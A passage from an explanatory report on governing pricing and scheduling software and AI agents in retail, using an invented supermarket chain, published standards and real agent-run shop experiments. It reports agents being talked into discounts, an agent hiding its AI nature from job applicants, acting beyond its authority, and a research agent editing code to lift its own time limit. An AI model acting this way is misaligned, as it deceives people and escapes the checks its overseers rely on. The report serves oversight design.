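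If Mobley wins, employers will still answer for their own decisions. Lin repeated in her order that an employer can't escape liability by delegating its functions, and landlords who used RealPage have had to defend themselves alongside it. The agency rule comes from discrimination law, so a shopper who paid too much or a cashier who lost a shift because of a typing error couldn't rely on it and would have to take the complaint to the shop.

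### An owner for each decision

The invented chain names one person for each of five decisions, with a deputy for holidays.

| Decision | Owner | Power she needs | What she answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Commercial director | Change what the software maximises | Prices or rotas that score well but harm people |
| Data | Head of data | Correct or cut off any input | Wrong inputs that she knew about or should have checked |
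| Guardrails | Operations director | Set limits and refuse exceptions | Harm that a sensible limit would have prevented |
| Review | Head of store support | Set reviewers' caseloads and design their screens | Errors that pass because reviewers lack information, time or authority |
| Stop | Duty manager | Switch the software off at any hour without asking | Harm that continues after a warning |

The duty manager's bonus must not depend on margins or wage costs, or she will have a reason to wait. In a single shop, the owner may have to take all five decisions herself.

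The five owners can still blame each other. If they can't agree within a day whose decision caused a problem, the chief executive answers for it, as well as for the decision to use the software.

### What the vendor's contract must provide

The Workday case suggests that the contract should first secure the chain's access to evidence. It should let the chain export its own inputs, settings and results in a readable form, including after the contract ends. It should also either provide test results that the chain may show to a court or regulator, or let the chain run its own tests.

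The vendor should announce any update 14 days ahead and keep the old version available in case the new one fails. The off switch must work without the vendor's help. When a worker or customer asks for an explanation, the vendor should supply the main factors behind the decision within two working days. Otherwise the chain could end up like the bank in the SCHUFA case, which couldn't explain a score it had bought.

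Vendors often limit their liability to a year's fees. If the chain pays €200,000 a year and a faulty price list costs €1.2 million, as in the earlier example, the chain bears at least €1 million even if the vendor caused the fault. It can negotiate a higher limit, buy insurance, or use guardrails to keep the largest possible loss small. Whatever it agrees with the vendor, the chain pays its customers and workers first and recovers the money afterwards.

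### Records that can rebuild a decision

Somebody who wasn't there should be able to work out why a jar of sauce cost €2.75 on a given day. For each decision, the chain therefore saves:

- the inputs as they stood at that moment
- the version of the model, the objective and the guardrails in force
- what the software proposed and whether a guardrail changed it
- who reviewed it, what her screen showed, how long she looked and what she changed
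- the price or message that the customer or worker received

The data an algorithm used to make a decision is easy to lose, because databases often overwrite old values. If someone corrects a wrong cost on Monday and the system keeps only the new figure, nobody can show on Tuesday why the price was wrong.

The chain makes 35,000 of these decisions a week, or about 1.8 million a year. At two kilobytes each, a year's records take up less than four gigabytes. Records about workers contain personal data, so the chain deletes them once the time limit for legal claims has passed, unless a dispute is still open.

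To test the records, someone from another department picks 20 decisions a month and tries to rebuild them. Even if she succeeds with all 20, up to 14% of the records could plausibly be incomplete. After a year without a failure, that figure falls to a little over 1%.

### How a customer or worker gets an answer

Every receipt and shift message gives a phone number. The person who answers can see the record of the decision and refund up to €50 or restore a shift on the spot. For anything else, a worker gets a written answer within two working days and a customer within ten. The written answer gives what happened, the main reason, and what the chain will do about it. Anyone who disagrees can ask a manager outside the store to reconsider the decision, in addition to any legal right to a review. A complaint never affects a worker's later rotas.

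Compensation should put people where they would have been without the mistake. For a customer, that usually means a refund. A worker gets her lost pay and any costs she can document, such as childcare, plus €20 for costs that are hard to prove, with no receipts required.

When a complaint reveals an error, the chain also searches its records for everyone else affected and pays them, as it does when a price breaks a guardrail. If only 12 of the 300 coffee buyers notice the wrong price and the chain refunds nobody else, it keeps the €576 it overcharged the other 288.

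### 300 cancelled shifts

Suppose the invented chain plans to close ten stores for two days from Saturday 7 November to install new tills. On Friday 10 July, a planner at head office enters the start date as 7/11. The vendor's form puts the month first, so the software records a closure starting the next day, 11 July. Checking the day of the week wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because 11 July is also a Saturday. At six that evening, the software cancels all 300 weekend shifts in the ten stores and texts the staff.

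A late cancellation normally needs the store manager's approval, but the chain had exempted closures because nobody can work in a closed store. The chain's rule of full pay for cancelled shifts didn't prevent the mistake either, because the software cancelled the shifts based on data that showed the stores as closed, not to save wages.

At 18:20, a store manager phones the duty manager. By 18:40, the duty manager has stopped the software and restored the rota. She has also texted all 300 workers again to tell them that their shifts are back and that anyone who has made other plans will still be paid. 240 of them come to work.

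All 300 receive their normal wages. At €120 for an eight-hour shift, this comes to €36,000, which the chain had already budgeted. The additional costs are:

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| An extra hour's pay for those who came in | 240 × €15 | €3,600 |
| Childcare and other expenses | 40 claims × €35 | €1,400 |
| Too few staff in the stores | 60 shifts × 8 hours × €45 | €21,600 |
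| Total | | €26,600 |

If nobody had answered the phone until Saturday morning and only 100 people had come in, the staff shortage alone would have cost €72,000. Having a duty manager on call at €300 a weekend costs €15,600 a year, so it pays for itself if it prevents one such loss every three years.

The planner isn't at fault, though she was closest to the mistake and is the easiest person to blame. She lacked the knowledge to prevent the harm. She wrote the date as people in her country do, the form didn't repeat it in words, and nothing warned her that the entry would cancel shifts that evening.

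The records show that the form had swapped a date for one store in April. The store manager reported it, and the head of data corrected that entry and closed the report. She knew about the fault, had three months to deal with it and could have had the form changed, so she bears most of the blame. The operations director bears some too. The chain already held back price lists with unusual totals, and a similar limit of 50 cancellations, well above the ten or so on an ordinary weekend, would have stopped all 300. The head of store support, who exempted closures from approval, made a smaller mistake, since she didn't know about the dates.

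The chain can probably recover little from the vendor, because the manual explained the date format and nobody had told the vendor about the April fault. If the vendor had changed the format in an update without the promised notice, the chain could have claimed the €26,600.

On Monday, the operations director writes to all 300 workers under her own name. She explains the wrong date, says that neither the store managers nor the planner was at fault, and tells them when the money will arrive and whom to call about expenses. The vendor changes the form to show the month in words. Closures now need the store manager's approval, and the limit of 50 applies to every kind of cancellation. The duty manager restarts the software only after somebody has entered the November closure in a test copy and checked that the July shifts are still there.

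## Using responsible-AI standards, and extending them to AI agents

The owners, records and complaint procedures at the invented chain overlap with those in published standards for firms that use AI. If the chain follows a standard, it doesn't have to draw up its own list of tasks, but it still has to decide how strict to be, for instance how many wrong prices a week to accept. The standards are easier to apply to forecasting software than to an AI agent, a general-purpose AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as agreeing a price with a customer and then ordering the stock.

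### NIST's framework and the pricing engine

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sorts a firm's work into four functions. The right-hand column applies them to the invented chain.

| Function | What the framework asks for | What the chain does for its pricing engine |
|---|---|---|
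| Govern | An inventory of AI systems, clear responsibilities, and plans for faults in vendors' software | Lists the engine, names an owner for each decision, and tests the off switch without the vendor's help |
| Map | A description of the system's purpose, limits and oversight, and of the people it affects | Writes down that the engine maximises margin, and that parents who buy infant formula have few alternatives |
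| Measure | Tests before launch and during use, with help from people who didn't build the system | Runs backtests, plants errors for reviewers, and compares prices in poorer and richer areas |
| Manage | A decision on whether to go ahead, priorities among the risks, and a way to switch the system off | Launches in ten stores, sets stop rules, and gives the duty manager power to halt price changes |

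The framework doesn't set a tolerance for risk, so a chain that accepts 600 wrong prices a week and one that accepts 60 can both follow it. It lists fairness among the features of trustworthy AI, but each chain must decide whether charging €6 more for a basket of staples in poorer areas is unfair. NIST doesn't inspect firms, so a chain can fill in a table like this one, change nothing, and claim to follow the framework.

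### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system, meaning the policies, staff, records and audits through which a firm controls its use of AI. The firm must assess the risks, including effects on individuals and society. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the firm must justify leaving any of them out. An outside body can certify the management system.

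The standard requires a firm to look for the cause when something goes wrong and to check whether the same fault could occur elsewhere. This would have helped with the 300 shifts that the invented chain cancelled by mistake. The head of data would have had to ask in April why the form had swapped a date, instead of only correcting that entry.

The certificate shows that an auditor found the required process in place, but it does not establish that the prices are right. The firm also chooses which parts of its business the certified system covers. A vendor's certificate for its own development work does not cover the objective the chain chose, or whether the chain's reviewers have time to read what they review. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the list of excluded controls.

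### The independent challenger

Banks use models to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, its guidance on managing the risks of these models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced it. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which someone other than the model's supporters examines the model critically and can get it changed.

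That person needs to understand the model, be independent enough to judge it objectively, and have enough standing for others to act on her findings. At the invented chain, the vendor's consultant has the expertise but wants to keep the contract. A store manager is independent of the vendor but can't make head office change anything. The chain could appoint an analyst from the finance department whose bonus doesn't depend on margins, and let her delay a launch.

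She checks whether the model's assumptions make sense, whether its results match what happened, and whether it still works as conditions change. She could build a simple model for comparison. If the engine recommends €3.00 for the pasta sauce and her model recommends €2.50, she looks for the assumption that explains the difference. The cause might be that the engine lacks competitors' prices, which a backtest on the same records wouldn't reveal.

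The guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data or depend on each other. Suppose one till in six stops sending its sales to the chain's database. The scheduling software forecasts fewer customers and schedules fewer cashiers. The pricing engine also estimates weak demand and cuts prices, which brings more people into stores that are now short of staff. The challenger has to test the two systems together to find this problem.

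The regulators leave banks wide discretion. A bank can check a minor model lightly. In an emergency, it can use a model before validating it, if it limits the use or watches the model more closely. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

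A shop that borrows the guidance should widen it in two ways. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would leave out most of the chain's guardrails, even though a badly set price ceiling can do as much damage as a bad forecast. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and its examples are a bank's own losses, reporting errors and poor decisions, which don't include harm to workers such as a cashier's lost childcare money.

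### Whether such programmes reduce harm

There is little evidence that following these standards reduces harm. The Federal Reserve attributes its revision of SR 11-7 to 15 years of supervisory experience and industry comments, not to data showing that banks that followed it lost less. For shops, a convincing study would compare how often customers were overcharged or shifts wrongly cancelled at firms that adopted a standard and at similar firms that didn't. Simply comparing firms with and without a certificate would mislead, because careful firms are probably more likely to seek one.

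Evidence on individual measures is better. Gap banned on-call shifts through its scheduling system, and the ban worked sooner than its rule on advance notice, which relied on managers. New York's law on hiring software led to few published audits. Both cases suggest that a programme does more good by changing what the software can do than by requiring a document.

The invented chain can at least test its own programme. It should count the faults that the challenger finds and the developers missed, and estimate what they would have cost. If she finds none in a year, the chain can plant a few, as it does for its reviewers, to see whether the software is good or the challenge is weak.

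### What AI developers' usage policies require

Firms that build on a general-purpose AI model must also follow its developer's usage policy, which is part of the contract.

| Developer and date of policy | Rule on human review |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | A qualified professional must review advice or decisions that directly affect individuals in areas such as employment, housing, finance and insurance |
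| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automating of high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing and credit |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm individual rights without human supervision in high-risk areas, such as employment and housing |

Under these texts, a person should review a decision to reject an applicant or dismiss a cashier, and probably a decision to cut someone's pay. Assigning one ordinary shift is unlikely to be a high-stakes decision, but a lasting cut in someone's hours could be. Grocery prices aren't on any of the three lists, but setting a tenant's rent might count as a housing decision. Anthropic has said that its rule covers consumer-facing uses and not dealings between businesses, so it's unclear whether the rule covers an employer's internal tool.

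The developers enforce these policies themselves, mainly by restricting or ending a customer's access. They can rarely see whether a manager read a file before approving a dismissal, and a worker generally can't enforce a contract between her employer and its supplier. Developers also revise the policies, so the chain should check its uses against the current version whenever it renews a contract or adds a task.

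### A Claude model runs a shop

In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked it. The company had already built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, searched for suppliers, set prices and answered customers over the office messaging system. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and avoid running out of money.

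The shop lost money. The agent found suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful items, but it priced metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. It didn't take up an offer to pay $100 for six cans of a soft drink available online for $15. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

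Customers talked the agent into discounts and free products. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. At the invented chain, a 25% discount on a €2.50 jar of sauce would cut the gross margin per jar from €1.30 to about €0.68, so a store that sells 90 jars a week at full price would have to sell 174 to earn the same total margin.

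Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes better results. Newer models ran the shop with better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. The agent still could not pay suppliers directly, so it had to go through a person before every purchase.

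Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive and required its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the second agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. In one message, it calculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80, so a shop should use ordinary software for arithmetic.

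Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow a procedure, which required it to research the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its quoted prices and delivery times increased, but both were more realistic. This is only weak evidence for checklists, because the models, tools and instructions changed during the same period. The employees buying from the agent had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

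People still had to correct the agents. Both were ready to agree a fixed price for a later delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeping agent had no authority to hire, but after a report of theft it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the setups in their newsroom also found ways to get free products. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the newsroom agent was quickly manipulated too.

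### Agents that hire and schedule people

Andon Labs then put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop with human staff. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026, and Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna decides what to sell and at what price.

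The agent also advertised jobs and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). When one applicant asked about the camera, the agent said it was an AI. But according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, the agent chose not to tell applicants when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so an error by the agent can't leave them unpaid.

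The AI agent running a store in San Francisco failed to schedule any staff for the second day, according to de Boer's *An AI Bot Is Actually Running a Retail Store in San Francisco*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions scheduling problems, as well as large, unnecessary orders. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds false statements, surveillance of staff and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. AI generated that summary, so its claims need to be checked before they are treated as proof.

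In August, Andon Labs announced that the agent had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. The agent had given the worker repeated warnings and extra training for months, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs' staff then told it to search its memory for policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. The agent recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

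The headlines overstate the agent's role. Asking whether someone is "still a good fit" invites a negative answer, and nobody knows whether the agent would have recommended dismissal without that question. Andon Labs says most of the other models it tested on the same case would have done the same, but if they got the same prompts, this doesn't show what the agent would have recommended without the question.

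The company's founders conclude that AI managers are too slow to dismiss people rather than too ruthless. Inconsistency may be the greater danger for workers. News Anyway reports that in July an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and the agent recorded "no issue". One person can lose her job under a rule that the agent doesn't apply to a colleague. A short program that counts late arrivals would apply the rule to everybody, and a human manager could then hear each worker's reasons.

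By August, the shop had not made a profit. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, citing Time, reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. It lost about $38,800, close to five months' rent at $7,500 a month. The real loss was larger if Andon Labs paid the rent or wages from another account, though unsold stock would offset some of it.

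In mid-April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with an agent based on Google's Gemini, which Euronews (2026) describes as handling everything from hiring to supplies. The café started with about $21,000, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*. By early May, it had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports. Much of the spending was probably on opening the café, so three weeks are too short to judge the business.

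*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company's account of how its AI agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. An ordinary stock system with a list of what the kitchen could use would have rejected both orders.

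These experiments show kinds of error that a pricing engine can't make, but they can't show how often an agent errs in a normal shop. They were small, they were run by companies with an interest in AI agents, and their customers often came to see the agent fail. Newer models may also do better.

### What changes when an agent decides

Unlike the invented chain's pricing engine, an agent reads messages from customers, so anyone who can write to it can try to influence the price. Suppose it refuses an unjustified discount 98% of the time and each attempt is independent. A customer who asks 50 times then has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of getting at least one, and she can tell her friends what worked.

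A second agent may not help much. If each agent lets a bad discount through with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both let it through with probability

***p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)**

If two agents each approve 20% of bad discounts and their errors are independent, only 4% of bad discounts pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, 16.8% pass, almost as many as the 20% that would pass one agent. Anthropic attributes its chief executive agent's poor record partly to its sharing an underlying model, and therefore many blind spots, with the shopkeeper agent. It was not an independent challenger by the banking regulators' test. Wharton suggests that AI tools could help people audit other AI output, but such a tool should use different information, or at least a different model.

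An agent also has no fixed forecast to backtest, because its decisions depend on its instructions, its notes, what a website showed that morning and how the customer phrased her request. The developer may also replace the model. The chain can instead write a set of test cases, such as a customer who claims that a manager promised her half price, and run each one many times with different wording. It should repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions or tools.

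An agent's errors can build up over a long sequence of steps. If a task takes 50 steps and each step is right 99% of the time, the agent completes the task without an error 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Raising that to 95% would require each step to be right 99.9% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, so the real success rate may be higher. But a wrong early assumption, such as that a café has a stove when it doesn't, can make every later step wrong.

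### Why agents need more than a human in the loop

A manager who uses a pricing engine delegates an action, such as changing a label, but one who uses an agent also delegates the choice of how to do the job. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, calls the difference between what someone asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the goal, make a poor plan or carry out a good plan badly, and the result may still look right.

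In their main example, an agent in a computational biology laboratory had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer passed the test. An agent at the invented chain could make the same mistake by setting prices for all 50 stores from one store's sales, and a check of average prices might not reveal it.

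Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the agent can and can't do, sees what it is doing, and has real control over it. Many of the agents they examined are designed more for checking the work afterwards than for watching or limiting it, but the records are often long and hard to follow. In one study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about American cities. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, so reviewing 40 such tasks a day would take about 20 hours.

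An agent's explanation of its own decisions can be incomplete or wrong, so relying on it is risky. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* calls for caution for the same reason. The post, in the agent's own words, says that most of its decisions on prices, orders and staff schedules happen without human input. A log of price changes and payments would be better evidence.

The report recommends setting an agent's permissions and limits before it starts, then watching for a few telling signs while it works. Firms that deploy agents should secure access to the records, decide who may stop an agent, and give those people time and training. Passi and Singh want these firms to share responsibility with the companies that build agents, so that the nearest employee doesn't take the blame for a system she couldn't control.

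Their diagnosis fits what happened in the shops, but they don't measure whether their remedies reduce errors. Their fieldwork also comes from science, where a right answer reached by a wrong method is a failure. A shop can tolerate some odd methods if the price is fair and nobody gets hurt, but it has less reason to do so when an agent chooses between job applicants, because an unfair method there is itself a harm.

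Passi and Singh also cite a 2024 test of an agent that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An agent may not keep to a limit it can change, so a guardrail has to sit in a system the agent can't edit, such as the till or the bank.

Official guidance on agents is less developed. The American banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 text because the technology is new and changing quickly, and told banks to rely on their own risk management. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask the industry for information about such models. NIST's framework can cover agents, and the EU's AI Act can cover those that employers use for high-risk purposes, but neither specifies how large a discount a shop's agent may give.

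### Limits for the invented chain's first agent

Suppose the chain wants an agent to sell party platters by chat. The agent would agree a price with the customer, order the ingredients and arrange for someone to prepare the food. A platter sells for €40 and costs the chain €20.

| What the agent does | Limit, and the system that enforces it | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a price | The till accepts €26 to €40 | Act and report |
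| Gives a discount | The till accepts only published codes | Act and report |
| Orders ingredients | The bank allows €500 a day; the stock system accepts only items the kitchen can use | Act and report up to €200 an order; approval above that |
| Adds hours for staff | The scheduling software checks notice and rest, and asks for volunteers | Act after approval |
| Hires, disciplines or dismisses someone, or changes her pay | No access | None; a manager does it |
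| Changes its own limits or records | No access | None |

The price floor and the spending limit cap the chain's losses without requiring anyone to read the agent's messages. If a persuasive customer got the agent to sell all of a week's 100 platters at €26, the chain would lose €1,400 of margin but still earn €600. Under the spending limit, three days of absurd orders over a long weekend can cost at most €1,500.

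Before the launch, the chain pays ten employees to spend a day trying to get platters for less than the published price. It brings in new testers every quarter, because testers may try less hard over time, as Anthropic's staff did after many months. The challenger from the finance department chooses some of the test cases and doesn't show them to the team that writes the agent's instructions.

Once the agent is running, its supervisor sees one line for each order, with the price, the cost, any discount and the extra staff hours. The system marks orders near the price floor, customers who have asked for a discount more than three times, and ingredients the store has never bought. The supervisor can stop the agent with one button, and customers then get a phone number for a person who can take their order.
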